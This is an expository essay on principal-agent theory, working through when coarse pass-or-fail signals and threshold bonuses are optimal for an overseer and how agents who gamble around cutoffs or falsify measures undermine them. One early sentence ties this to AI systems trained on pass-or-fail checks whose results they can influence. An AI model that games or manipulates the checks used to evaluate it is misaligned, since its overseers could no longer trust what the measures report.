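# When Coarse Performance Signals Are Optimal for an Overseer Whose Agent Influences What Is Measured

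## An overseer, an agent and a signal

A principal-agent problem arises when one party relies on another's work but cannot observe the effort that goes into it, as with employers and salespeople, clients and lawyers, or boards and chief executives. The overseer, whom economists call the principal, sets a reward and has to tie it to something observable, called a signal. The agent does the work and responds to the reward. Many signals are coarse, meaning that they have few values, sometimes only pass and fail, and so merge outcomes that a finer measure would separate. Economic theory supplies several conditions under which a two-valued signal is optimal. Some coarse signals are the overseer's best choice, but others are the best choice of an agent who influenced the measure, and with these the overseer can lose nearly all the gain from the agent's effort. The question of whom a coarse signal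 benefits arises for AI systems because developers train and evaluate many of them on pass-or-fail checks whose results the systems can influence.

### The basic model

The overseer first announces a payment rule w(s), which sets the payment for each signal value s. The agent then chooses an action e, usually a level of effort, at a private cost c(e). Effort changes the probabilities of good and bad outcomes but doesn't guarantee either. The signal depends on the outcome through an information structure, which gives the probability of each signal value for each true outcome. The overseer then pays the agent according to the signal. Both parties know all the probabilities beforehand, so the overseer can work out which effort a given rule will produce without seeing it.

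Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, sets out the two constraints that any workable rule must meet. Incentive compatibility requires the intended action to be the agent's own best choice under the rule. For an agent who cares only about expected money, this means

E[w(s) | e] − c(e) ≥ E[w(s) | e′] − c(e′) for every other action e′.

The agent participates only if the left-hand side is at least as large as its outside option, which is what it could get elsewhere. Many models also assume limited liability, which sets a minimum payment, usually zero, so the overseer can withhold a bonus but cannot impose a fine. The benchmark is the first-best action, which maximises total value minus the cost of effort, as if effort were observable. Rent is whatever the agent receives beyond the cost of effort and the outside option.

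*Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones, 2023) begins with nearly the smallest case that has an overseer, an agent and a signal. Suppose high effort costs the agent 0.3 and always yields output 1, while low effort costs nothing and yields output 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. The outside option is worth nothing, and the overseer sees output but not effort. High effort is first-best because it creates a surplus of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, against 0.2 for low effort.

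The overseer pays a bonus w when output is 1 and nothing when it is 0. The agent prefers high effort if w − 0.3 ≥ 0.2w, which gives w ≥ 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. At the lowest such bonus, the overseer keeps 0.625 and the agent earns a rent of 0.075 after the cost of effort. The overseer has to leave the agent this rent because an idle agent still gets the bonus one time in five, which is worth 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075.

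If the overseer can fine the agent, the agent's rent disappears. For example, the overseer could pay 0.3 for output 1 and charge 0.075 for output 0. High effort then brings the agent 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and low effort brings 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.075 = 0, so high effort is tied for the best choice and the overseer keeps the whole 0.7. The agent never pays the fine, because high effort never fails. Holmström gives the general version for a risk-neutral agent, one who cares about average pay and not about its spread. The overseer in effect rents out the task for a fixed fee, and the agent keeps all the output and bears all the losses. Limited liability rules this out, which reduces the work done as well as shifting money to the agent. With these probabilities, high effort is worth its cost up to c = 0.8, but an overseer who must leave the agent a rent will pay for it only up to c = 0.64, so worthwhile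 work goes undone when c is between the two.

The likelihood ratio generalises the arithmetic. For a signal value s it is

ℓ(s) = (probability of s under the other action) / (probability of s under the intended action).

A low ratio means that a shirking agent rarely produces that value. If the overseer pays a bonus only when the signal is s, the expected payment must be at least c/(1 − ℓ(s)) to satisfy incentive compatibility. In the example, ℓ(1) = 0.2, so the minimum is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, as before.

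Garbling means adding noise to a signal or merging its values, and it can only remove information. Suppose the overseer sees only a report of output, which is wrong one time in ten. A hard-working agent gets a good report with probability 0.9 and an idle one with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The likelihood ratio of a good report rises to about 0.29, the expected payment to 0.42 and the rent to 0.12. Effort and output do not change, but the noise moves about 0.05 from the overseer to the agent.

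### The informativeness principle

If noise costs the overseer money, extra information should save some. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when a second signal y is worth having for an overseer who already sees x. His agent is risk-averse, so the friction is a different one: pay that swings with luck is unpleasant, and the overseer has to compensate the agent for it. With two actions, low (L) and high (H), the best rule satisfies

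1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)],

where u′ is the agent's marginal utility of money, f_L(x) and f_H(x) are the probabilities of x under the two actions, and λ and μ are the shadow prices of participation and incentive compatibility. Only the likelihood ratio on the right-hand side varies with x. Pay therefore falls where the evidence speaks against high effort and rises where it speaks for it, although the overseer already knows which effort the rule will produce.

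If the overseer also sees a second signal y, the best rule depends on y if and only if the likelihood ratio does. The second signal therefore has value exactly when it carries information about the agent's action beyond what x carries, a result called the informativeness principle. It has no value when the joint probability splits as f(x, y | e) = g(x, y) · h(x, e), that is, when x is a sufficient statistic for the pair. An informative y has value however noisy it is, because a small adjustment of pay in response to y has a first-order benefit for incentives but adds only second-order risk.

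Insurance illustrates the principle. If a policyholder's care affects whether an accident happens but not how bad it is, the size of the damage provides no evidence about care beyond the fact that an accident happened. A risk-neutral insurer should then charge a flat deductible and cover the rest. This payment rule has only two levels, but it discards no evidence about care. If care also reduced the damage, a flat deductible would ignore the evidence that the size of the damage provides.

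The informativeness principle counts against coarse signals in general. Turning a detailed score into pass or fail is a garbling, and under Holmström's assumptions it hurts the overseer whenever the merged scores had different likelihood ratios. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, give a simpler argument that needs hardly any assumptions. More information can never raise the overseer's cost, provided the overseer can commit to a rule that ignores it. Yet real contracts often leave out informative signals. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of chief executives' bonuses, which firms often do not index to industry performance, so executives gain or lose from luck that the firm could filter out. Holmström's 1979 paper offers a partial reason for using two values, which is that even a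 two-valued summary of y improves on ignoring y, and two-valued rules are easier to administer. This does not show that a coarse signal is better than the detailed one it summarizes.

Limited liability considerably weakens the informativeness principle. *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) shows that an informative signal may have no value to the overseer when a risk-neutral agent cannot be paid less than zero. In one example, high output is 3/8 as likely under low effort as under high effort, whatever the extra signal shows. Low output is three times as likely under low effort as under high effort when the extra signal takes one value, and one and a half times as likely when it takes the other. The extra signal is informative only when output is low, but the agent already gets nothing then, so the overseer cannot use the signal to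 reduce the agent's pay.

A signal must also be relevant to the temptation the agent faces. The 2019 paper by Chaigneau and colleagues gives the example of an employee who would never skip work but would gladly spend the firm's money on a pet project. Hours in the office are informative about shirking but useless for overseeing this employee.

### Ranking signals, and two kinds of coarseness

The informativeness principle compares a signal with the same signal plus additional information, but overseers often have to choose between two measures, neither of which contains the other. Under Blackwell's classical test, signal A is better than signal B if B is a garbling of A. If each signal is written as a matrix with a row for every true outcome and a column for every signal value, this means that B = AG for some matrix G with no negative entries and rows that sum to one. Many pairs of signals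 can't be ranked this way in either direction. Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, shows that overseers can rank more pairs. For a risk-neutral agent under limited liability, the rows of G need not sum to one. The ranking then depends on how informative each signal's most informative values are, regardless of how often they occur. Frequency matters again when the agent is risk-averse, because a large but rare bonus exposes the agent to risk. Xia's condition for that case is stricter, though in general still weaker than Blackwell's.

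Xia's running example has two outcomes, left and right. The agent can raise the probability of right as high as 1, at a cost equal to that probability squared. The firm wants full effort but sees only one of three signals. The table shows the expected payment needed for full effort, based on Xia's figures and the same method.

| Signal | Risk-neutral agent | Risk-averse agent (utility √payment) |
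|---|---|---|
| Two values, correct 70% of the time | 3.50 | 17.5 |
| Three values: blank half the time, otherwise correct 80% of the time | 2.67 | 17.8 |
| Four values: strong (80% correct) or weak (60% correct), equally often | 2.67 | 15.5 |

The three-valued signal merges the four-valued signal's two weak values into a blank. With the risk-neutral agent, merging them costs the firm nothing, because it pays only on a strong "right" either way. With the risk-averse agent, it costs the firm 2.3, because the firm can no longer reduce the agent's risk with a small payment on a weak "right". So coarse signals are much more puzzling when agents are risk-averse than when they are risk-neutral and the only friction is a floor on pay.

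The risk-neutral column also covers both coarse payment rules and coarse signals, which are easy to confuse. A firm that sees all four values and pays a single bonus on one of them has a fine signal but a coarse payment rule, meaning one with few payment levels. It chose where to draw the line and can redraw it if costs or probabilities change. A firm that receives only "strong right" or "anything else" has a coarse signal. It pays the same amounts and gets the same effort, but someone has drawn the line before the firm sets pay, and the firm can't move it if it is badly placed.

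Research on overseers who design their own monitoring includes both coarse signals and coarse payment rules. In *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018), the overseer creates a coarse signal by sorting performance data into finitely many categories, and pays for the information they carry. In *Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020), the overseer buys evidence piece by piece and ends up with two possible wages, so the payment rule is coarse even though the evidence may be quite detailed.

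### How an agent can influence the signal

So far the information structure has been a fixed feature of the job. Often it is not fixed, and then we have to ask who chose a coarse rule and who gains from it. An insurer that charges a flat deductible chose the rule itself and loses nothing by it. Li and Yang's overseer gives up some information and saves on monitoring. The answer can be very different when the agent can influence the signal, and the timing matters a good deal.

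The agent may help to choose the measure before the overseer sets the pay. Mahzoon and colleagues mention footballers who negotiate over which statistics their bonuses will depend on, and the long-standing complaint that chief executives and the boards that set their pay trade favours at the shareholders' expense. In their model, the agent picks the information structure, the overseer sets the best payment rule for it, and the agent then chooses effort. They assume that the agent is bound by the choice of measure, as if by a contract that courts enforce, but remains free to choose its effort. Noise raised the rent in the example above, so the agent has a reason to want a noisy measure. If the agent can choose any measure, it can leave the overseer no better off than under low effort, even though the overseer's payment rule is a best response to the signal that the agent designed.

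Other agents take the rule as given and change the risks they run. Say a salesperson expects to sell 95 units and earns a bonus at 100. A gamble that ends in 80 or 110 with equal probability has the same average, but it turns a certain miss into an even chance of the bonus. In a 2020 model by Barron and co-authors, as Mahzoon and colleagues describe it, the overseer first commits to a rule, and the agent then adds noise that leaves average output unchanged. Holmström describes a related tactic that involves no risk. A salesperson who is hopelessly short of the monthly target, or has already passed it, pushes new sales into the next month to get a head start on the next bonus. By choosing a threshold, the overseer gives the salesperson a strong reason to gamble or delay sales. Pay that rises by the same amount with every sale gives no reason to do either.

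Falsification changes the input to the measurement but not the quality of the work. An investigation into the 2009 competency tests in Atlanta's public schools found cheating at 44 of 56 schools and found that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. At Wells Fargo, managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts their customers had not requested. Holmström, who recounts both cases, puts the bank's profit from these accounts at $2.6 million, against $185 million in penalties and much larger damage to its reputation.

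His lecture also has a small model of such manipulation. The overseer values only real work e₁, but the measure records x = e₁ + e₂, where e₂ is manipulation, and the agent earns α for each unit of x. Suppose each activity costs the agent half its square. The agent then sets both equal to α, and the total surplus is α − α²/2 − α²/2 = α − α². At α = 1, the ideal rate if manipulation were impossible, the agent does the right amount of real work, but the cost of manipulation cancels its entire net value and the surplus is zero. The best rate is α = 1/2. Real work is then half its first-best level, and the surplus is 1/4, compared with 1/2 without manipulation. Half of that loss is the cost of the remaining manipulation, and the other half is the net value of the real work lost because the rate is lower.

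## Pass-or-fail pay when the signal is fixed

If the agent can change the signal only by working, the overseer chooses any coarse payment rule to save money. When the agent is risk-neutral and the overseer cannot fine it, a coarse rule is best for the overseer even if the signal is detailed. This is because the overseer's problem is a linear programme, in which average pay and the incentive to work are both sums of the payments, each multiplied by a fixed number. The solutions of linear programmes lie at extremes, so the overseer pays as much as possible for some results and nothing for others.

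### Paying only for the most telling result

Let p_s be the probability of signal value s if the agent works, q_s its probability if the agent shirks, and c the cost of work. The overseer chooses the payments w_s to

minimise Σ p_s w_s

subject to Σ (p_s − q_s) w_s ≥ c, and w_s ≥ 0 for every s.

The sum to minimise is average pay when the agent works, and the constraint below it is incentive compatibility. If the outside option is worth zero, the participation constraint holds automatically, because a shirking agent gets at least zero and a working agent does at least as well.

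Let x_s = p_s w_s be the overseer's average spending on value s, and let ℓ(s) = q_s/p_s be the likelihood ratio. The constraint becomes Σ [1 − ℓ(s)] x_s ≥ c, so each unit of average spending on s provides 1 − ℓ(s) units of incentive. If the overseer spends anything on a value that does not have the lowest ratio, it can get more incentive by moving that money to a value that does, and then reduce the bonus until the agent is only just willing to work. The cheapest rule therefore pays only where the likelihood ratio is lowest, and costs c/(1 − ℓ_min) on average. Chaigneau and colleagues prove the same result for an overseer who sees output together with an extra signal. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) points out, in a model with several agents, that several values can tie for the lowest ratio. The overseer can then divide the bonus among those values at no extra cost.

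For example, suppose the overseer sees a grade of A, B or C, and work costs the agent 0.1.

| Grade | Probability under work | Probability under shirking | Likelihood ratio | Incentive per unit of average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

If the overseer pays only for an A, the bonus w must satisfy (0.3 − 0.1)w = 0.1, so w = 0.5. Average pay is then 0.15, and the agent's rent is 0.05. Paying only for a B would require a bonus of 1 and cost 0.4 on average. Although a B is also evidence of work, the overseer pays nothing for it because the same average pay gives the agent more than twice as much incentive when it rewards an A.

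### A ceiling on pay places the threshold

A rule that pays only for the best result can require a very large bonus if that result is rare. The overseer may not have the money, or the reward may be fixed in size, like a promotion. Georgiadis and Szentes, citing a survey by Prendergast, mention dismissal as perhaps the most common case, where wages hardly vary with performance but a poor performer loses the job.

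Suppose the overseer can pay at most 0.4. Paying that much for an A provides 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 of the 0.1 the agent needs, and paying 0.2 for a B provides the other 0.02. If the maximum falls to 1/3, an A provides only about 0.067, and the payment for a B must rise to 1/3 to make up the difference. The overseer then pays the same bonus for any grade of B or better.

| Highest possible payment | Pay for A | Pay for B | Pay for C | Average pay | Rent |
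|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.133 |

If the ceiling is below 1/3, no payment rule gets the agent to work. The pass mark therefore belongs at A when the ceiling is high and at B when it is low, with an intermediate payment for ceilings in between. A lower ceiling also raises average pay, so the agent gains from a limit on its bonus as long as the overseer still finds the work worth paying for.

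The general solution has the same form. Let μ be the increase in average pay needed to provide one more unit of incentive. Raising the payment w_s then changes the overseer's total cost at the rate p_s[1 − μ(1 − ℓ(s))]. The overseer pays the maximum where this rate is negative and nothing where it is positive. Only a signal value where the rate is exactly zero can receive a payment in between. With the ceiling at 0.4, μ is 4 and B is the signal value that receives the intermediate payment. When the signal is continuous, any single value has probability zero, so in practice only two payments remain.

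*Midterm Review* (2026) proves this for a continuous measure of output on which higher values are always stronger evidence of work. If a rule with payments between zero and a cap M gets the agent to work, so does the threshold rule that pays M or nothing and has the same average cost when the agent works. In the paper's example, the incentive per unit of prize is greatest when the pass mark is set where the likelihood ratio equals one, and it weakens as the pass mark moves away in either direction. If the prize is too small even at that pass mark, the overseer can't get the agent to work at all.

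An overseer who makes only two payments needs only a two-valued signal, but the cutoff has to be in the right place. In the grades example with no ceiling, an overseer who sees only "A" or "not A" still pays 0.15, but one who sees only "B or better" or "C" pays 0.233. With a ceiling of 0.4, a pass mark at B again costs 0.233, compared with 0.20 for the full set of grades. A pass mark at A, the better choice without a ceiling, now fails because the largest possible prize supplies only 0.08 of incentive and the agent shirks.

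### How the literature reaches bonuses and debt

The ceiling on pay can be the agent's output. Innes (1990), in *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices*, studied an overseer who also has limited liability and so cannot pay out more than the agent produces. As Chaigneau and colleagues restate the result, the overseer then uses a "live-or-die" contract, which gives the agent nothing if output is below a threshold and the whole output if it is above. Without any limit on payments, an optimal rule often doesn't exist when output is continuous, because the overseer can always save a little more by paying a larger bonus on a narrower range of results.

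Live-or-die contracts give both parties a reason to manipulate output. If the threshold is 100, an agent who has produced 99 gets nothing, but could borrow 1 to reach the threshold, receive all 100 and repay the loan. If output is 101, the overseer gets nothing, but could destroy 2 units and keep the remaining 99. Innes therefore adds two monotonicity constraints. Pay can't fall as output rises, and it can't rise by more than output does. Under these constraints, when higher output is always stronger evidence of work, the best rule is debt. The overseer takes all output up to a fixed amount z, and the agent keeps the rest, which is max(q − z, 0) for an output of q. The linear programme's solution is still extreme, but now in the slope of pay, which is zero below z and as steep as the constraint allows above it.

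The usual defence of monotone pay is that it guards against manipulation, though the model does not include borrowing or destroying output as actions. The constraints rule out any contract that would tempt either party to manipulate output, however hard that would be. This is reasonable if an agent can borrow secretly and cheaply. If a loan would show up in the accounts, the overseer may be giving up a cheaper contract for no good reason.

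Monotonicity, the requirement that pay never fall as output rises, can sometimes produce pass-or-fail pay on its own. Suppose high sales are mostly luck. A salesperson who works has low, medium or high sales with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, against 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 for one who shirks, and work again costs 0.1. Medium sales are the best evidence of work, so the cheapest rule pays about 0.29 for medium sales and nothing for high ones, at an average cost of 0.143. But a salesperson with high sales would then hide some of them. If pay can't fall as sales rise, the overseer does best with a single bonus of 0.25 for medium sales or better, at an average cost of 0.175. The overseer pays the extra 0.032 to remove the reason to hide sales.

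Oyer (2000), in *A Theory of Sales Quotas with Limited Liability and Rent Sharing*, used similar reasoning to derive a bonus for meeting a quota. Georgiadis and Szentes describe the model as one where pay has to increase with output and the evidence for effort is strongest at an intermediate level of sales. Oyer also assumed that an optimal contract exists and used the first-order approach, which checks only that the agent can't gain from a small change in effort.

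Jiang (2025), in *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, shows that this check can miss the best contract. In Jiang's example, output is effort a plus random luck that averages 1 and is never negative, effort costs a²/2, and the agent's outside option is worth 1. With a bonus of 3/2 for output of at least 1, the agent chooses a = 1, since that makes the bonus certain and less effort would put it at risk. The agent's payoff therefore has a kink at its peak, and the first-order approach, which requires a flat peak, wrongly rejects the bonus contract. The contract is first-best because total value minus effort cost is largest at a = 1 and the agent gets exactly its outside option. The overseer keeps 0.5, compared with 0.464 under the best rule that pays a fixed share of output. Jiang also gives conditions for quota bonuses that do not depend on the first-order approach.

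A ceiling on pay can also arise when no court will enforce the overseer's promises. In Levin (2003), *Relational Incentive Contracts*, overseer and agent deal with each other repeatedly, and only the value of continuing keeps them to their word. An overseer won't pay a bonus larger than the relationship is worth to it, which limits how much it can credibly promise. When effort is hidden, Levin finds that the best contract has just two levels of pay. Georgiadis and Szentes explain this and several similar results by showing that when the agent values money linearly, the overseer's problem is a linear programme, and limits on the lowest and highest wage make its solution a single bonus.

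Whether debt or a bonus is best thus depends on the constraints and on which outcomes give evidence of effort. Poblete and Spulber (2011) reduce the choice to a "critical ratio", which measures the return to giving the agent incentives in each state of the world. The best contract is debt if the ratio rises with the state, and a capped bonus if it falls.

### Information the overseer cannot use

With no ceiling on pay, an extra signal helps only if it divides the result that is the strongest evidence of work into better and worse evidence, or if it reveals an even lower likelihood ratio within another result. Suppose a second examiner can divide the A grades into strong ones, with probability 0.15 under work and 0.03 under shirking, and weak ones, with probabilities 0.15 and 0.07. The overseer then pays 0.83 for a strong A and nothing for any other result, and average pay falls from 0.15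 to 0.125. If the examiner could only divide the C grades into bad and very bad, the overseer would pay nothing for that information.

When pay has a ceiling, information is useful only if it could move a result across the pass mark. If the overseer can pay at most 0.4, the same division of A grades no longer saves anything. Strong and weak A's are both better evidence than a B, so the overseer pays 0.4 for either, and average pay stays at 0.20. Chaigneau and colleagues prove a version of this rule for continuous output with limited liability on both sides. In their model, an extra signal has value if and only if it is informative about effort at the threshold output, so a signal can be informative at almost every other output and still have no value.

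Chaigneau and colleagues use this to defend paying executives for luck. A manager whose firm collapses gets nothing whether the cause was shirking or a bad year for the industry, so the firm has no reason to find out which. The argument applies only to extreme outcomes. A later paper, *How should performance signals affect contracts?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2022), examines how a useful signal should move the threshold. Weak industry performance should lower it. Evidence that output measures effort precisely should lower high thresholds and raise low ones.

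### A fixed prize for a close forecast

Many agents, such as forecasters and consultants, produce information, and the overseer can only compare their reports with what later happens. Wu (2026), in *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, asks when the overseer should pay a fixed prize for a report that is close enough and nothing otherwise. The agent observes the true state plus an error ε/λ, where ε has a symmetric, single-peaked density φ and λ is the precision, which the agent chooses at a cost. The overseer sees neither the precision nor the agent's observation. It has a fixed budget and no use for leftover money, and it wants the agent to choose the highest precision possible and report truthfully.

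Wu's condition uses the elasticity of the error density φ, η(x) = −xφ′(x)/φ(x), which is the percentage by which the density falls when the error x grows by one per cent. A fixed prize for closeness is optimal for every cost function if and only if max{η(x), 1} never decreases as x grows. This holds for normally distributed errors, where η(x) = x², and for the Laplace, logistic and uniform distributions.

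The condition comes from how precision changes the chance of each error. When precision rises by one per cent, the density at a given error changes by 1 − η per cent, with η measured at the error times the precision. Small errors, where η is below 1, become more likely, so the overseer strengthens the incentive by paying the full prize for all of them. Larger errors become less likely, but the overseer may have to pay for some of them to get the agent to accept the job. If η keeps rising with the size of the error, the density falls least for the larger errors closest to the truth, so the overseer extends the prize to those first. With normal errors, the best cutoff is one standard deviation of the agent's error, and the agent wins about 68% of the time. If the agent would turn the job down on those terms, the overseer has to set a wider cutoff.

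In Wu's counterexample, the density is flat for very small errors, proportional to exp(1/|x|) from there up to 1, and zero beyond. Over the middle range, η(x) = 1/x, which is above 1 and decreases with x, so more precision removes errors just outside the flat part faster than errors further out. The overseer can take the prize away from some errors inside the cutoff and give it to equally likely ones outside. The agent then earns the same at the old precision but gains more from being slightly more precise. For some ordinary cost functions, no simple cutoff is optimal.

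The condition is different for an overseer who would rather save the money. If the agent is risk-neutral and its costs are convex and start from zero, Wu shows that a cutoff is the cheapest way to reach any feasible precision exactly when min{η(x), 1} never decreases. The density in the counterexample meets this condition, so a cutoff is optimal for an overseer who wants to save, even though it is not optimal for one with a budget to use up. If both conditions hold, η never decreases, so smaller errors are always better evidence of precision.

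The size of the prize again determines the cutoff. Suppose errors are normal, each unit of precision costs 0.3, and the saving overseer wants a precision of 1. With a prize of 1, Wu's formula gives a cutoff of about 0.41 and average pay of about 0.317. With a prize of 2, the cutoff falls to 0.19 and average pay to 0.304. A larger prize lets the overseer pay only for the closest forecasts, where each unit of average pay creates the most incentive.

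### When the assumptions fail

The agent's risk neutrality matters a great deal when the overseer values money. With the same three grades, an agent whose utility is the square root of its pay would get about 0.18 for an A and 0.02 for a B, even with no ceiling, because spreading pay over both grades reduces risk. Georgiadis and Szentes note that, with a fixed signal, a single bonus is optimal for such an agent only if the likelihood ratio takes exactly two values, which is unlikely for ordinary output. That condition changes when the overseer designs the monitoring and pays for it. Wu's overseer, by contrast, has a fixed budget and gains nothing by paying less, so a cutoff is optimal whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

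The overseer also has to know how work and shirking change the grades. Suppose it has misjudged shirking, which really gives an A with probability 0.2 and a B with probability 0.2. With a bonus of 0.5 for an A, working then raises the agent's expected pay by only 0.05, so the agent shirks. A bonus of 1/3 for B or better still works, because a shirking agent gets one of those grades 40% of the time under both the original estimates and the true probabilities. The lower pass mark costs 0.083 more on average when the original estimates are right, but it protects the overseer against this mistake.

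If the agent knows the probabilities and costs better than the overseer does, the overseer might offer a menu of contracts and let the agent choose. Gottlieb and Moreira (2021), in *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, find that the best menu contains a single contract under a separability condition, which holds, for instance, when output has only two values. That contract is debt if higher output is always better evidence of effort and the overseer's share must never fall as output rises. So the best contract can be simple even when the overseer knows less than the agent, but it isn't always a two-level bonus.

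The most fragile assumption here is that the agent affects the signal only through effort. It fails if the agent can gamble around a cutoff or falsify the signal. Suppose the agent can change any grade to any other at a cost of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.5 for an A, an agent who misses the A alters the grade and still gains 0.1. Missing an A now reduces the agent's payoff by only 0.4, so the extra 0.2 chance of an A from working is worth 0.08, and the agent shirks. A bigger bonus doesn't help, because the agent can still alter the grade for 0.4. The cost of altering a grade therefore caps pay, and the overseer's best rule is again 0.4 for an A and 0.2 for a B. If altering a grade costs less than 1/3, no payment rule gets the agent to work.

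## Pass-or-fail monitoring when information costs something

Risk aversion weakened the case for a single bonus, but in those examples the overseer got its detailed signal for free. An overseer who has to pay for evidence, through audits, customer surveys or managers' time, may choose to gather too little to support several levels of pay. Georgiadis and Szentes show that a single bonus can then be optimal even for a risk-averse agent. The agent still affects the evidence only by working, so if the signal is coarse, it is because the overseer chose to make it so.

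### Watching until the record is clear

In their model, the agent chooses an effort level a once, and the overseer then watches a running record X that drifts upwards at rate a but also moves at random. Over a short time dt the record changes by

dX = a dt + dB,

where B is a Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous noise. Each unit of watching time costs 1. Before the agent acts, the overseer commits to a rule for when to stop watching, which can depend on everything it has seen so far, and to a wage for every possible record. Wages can't fall below a minimum. The overseer wants a target effort a* at the lowest total cost of wages and watching.

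The first step reduces the whole record to one number, the score. If the overseer stops at time τ, the score is s = X_τ − a*τ, the difference between the record and what the target effort would produce on average by then. A little more effort makes records with high scores more likely and records with low scores less likely, so the score has the same role as the likelihood ratio did with two actions. The best wage depends only on the score, not on the path that led to it.

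The second step replaces stopping rules with distributions of scores. When the agent supplies the target effort, the score is pure noise and averages zero. A known result in probability theory gives the converse. The overseer can produce any distribution of scores that has mean zero and finite variance by choosing a suitable stopping rule, and the shortest average watching time that produces it equals its variance. The overseer's problem is therefore to choose a distribution of scores and a wage W(s) for each score to

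minimise E[W(s) + s²]

subject to E[s·u(W(s))] ≥ c′(a*), and W(s) ≥ the minimum wage,

where u is the agent's utility of money and c′(a*) is the cost to the agent of a little more effort at the target. The first constraint is incentive compatibility, checked only for small changes in effort.

In the third step, Georgiadis and Szentes turn this into a zero-sum game between the overseer and a fictitious opponent called Nature. Nature chooses λ, the price of a unit of incentive, to make the overseer's total cost as high as possible, and the overseer chooses the distribution of scores to make it as low as possible. For a given λ, each score has a net cost of

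Z(s) = W(s) − λ[s·u(W(s)) − c′(a*)] + s².

The overseer wants the lowest average of Z among distributions with mean zero. If λ is high enough, the curve Z bends upwards at low scores, downwards over a middle range, and upwards again at high scores, where the cost of watching dominates. A straight line can then touch the curve from below at one negative and one positive score. Mixing those two scores gives the lowest average, and any weight on a third score would raise it. The overseer could also choose not to watch, but then the agent would have no incentive and Nature would raise λ without limit. In equilibrium, λ is just high enough for the agent to supply the target effort.

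With two scores there are two wages. The overseer watches until the record is a certain distance above or below the line a*t, then pays a bonus if it is above and the minimum wage if it is below.

For example, suppose the failing score is −x and the passing score is y. An agent who supplies the target effort passes with probability x/(x + y), the average cost of watching is xy, and the bonus has to raise the agent's utility by c′(a*)(1/x + 1/y). Let utility be the logarithm of the wage, and let the minimum wage and c′(a*) both be 1. The cheapest test then has a failing score of about −0.54 and a passing score of about 2.87. The agent passes only 16% of the time, and earns nearly nine times the minimum wage when that happens. On average, watching costs 1.56 and bonuses cost 1.26, for a total of 2.82 above the minimum wage. With scores of −1 and 1, watching costs only 1, but the agent earns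 a bonus half the time, which brings the total to 4.19.

### Why risk aversion and flexibility matter

The result depends on the cost of watching eventually outweighing the benefit of a higher passing score. Georgiadis and Szentes show that this happens for every agent with constant absolute risk aversion, whose dislike of a given gamble in money doesn't change with wealth. For constant relative risk aversion, where utility is w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), the coefficient γ has to be above one half. The value of the incentives from a high score, net of the wage, grows in proportion to s^(1/γ), while the cost of watching grows in proportion to s², so the cost grows faster only if γ is above one half. Logarithmic utility, used in the example, is the case γ = 1.

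If γ is below one half, there is no best contract, because the overseer can always do better by raising the passing score. As the passing score rises, the failing score moves towards zero, and the agent almost always gets the minimum wage but has a tiny chance of an enormous bonus. Total cost falls towards the minimum wage, which is what the overseer would pay if it could observe effort. The contract still has a single bonus, but the overseer needs unlimited funds. A ceiling on pay would stop total cost from getting arbitrarily close to the minimum wage. For other utility functions, Georgiadis and Szentes prove only that if the game has an equilibrium, some optimal contract has two or three wages.

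Pass-or-fail pay is optimal only if the overseer can also stop early. If it must choose the watching time in advance, the score follows a normal distribution and each score above a certain level earns a different wage. In the logarithmic example, the best fixed time is about 2. The wage stays at the minimum until the score reaches about 0.25 and then rises in proportion to the score. The total cost is 3.73 above the minimum wage, about a third more than with flexible stopping. Costly information is therefore not sufficient for pass-or-fail pay, since an overseer who buys a normally distributed measure and pays for its precision will generally want many levels of pay.

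Georgiadis and Szentes find that if the overseer gets some information free, such as a firm's accounts, it should buy more only when the free score falls in a middle range. Outside that range, pay follows the free score and can take many values, so their case for pass-or-fail monitoring does not cover every audit. They also show that checking small changes in effort is enough when the agent's cost of effort rises steeply around the target. They don't need this condition when there are only two effort levels.

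The overseer must also commit to monitoring in advance. It already knows how much effort the contract will produce, so once the agent has worked, it would rather not pay for monitoring.

### Paying for finer categories

In Li and Yang's model, the overseer already has the raw data, and the cost comes from sorting them. Their example is a call centre, where software turns recorded conversations into ratings such as "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory". A risk-averse agent chooses high or low effort, and the overseer chooses the categories and a wage for each. The cost of sorting depends only on how likely each category is, and it rises whenever the overseer splits a category in two.

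In the best design, each category covers an interval of likelihood ratios, and better evidence of effort earns a higher wage. Suppose instead that a high-wage category contained some weak evidence and a lower-wage category contained equally likely strong evidence. Swapping the two would leave the categories' probabilities, and so the sorting cost, unchanged, but it would strengthen the agent's incentive and let the overseer cut pay. The best design also has no two categories with the same average likelihood ratio, because the overseer could merge them and lower the sorting cost without changing any wage.

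This explains where the cutoffs go but not why there should be only one. In Li and Yang's main example, utility is the square root of the wage, and z, one minus the likelihood ratio, is uniform between −1/2 and 1/2 when the agent works. With N categories, the best cutoffs are (2n − 1)/(4N − 2) for n = 1 to N − 1. Given c, the agent's disutility from high effort, their formula gives the average wage.

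| Categories | Best cutoffs for z | Average wage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 27c² |
| 3 | 1/10, 3/10 | 25c² |
| 4 | 1/14, 3/14, 5/14 | 24.5c² |
| No limit | every value separate | 24c² |

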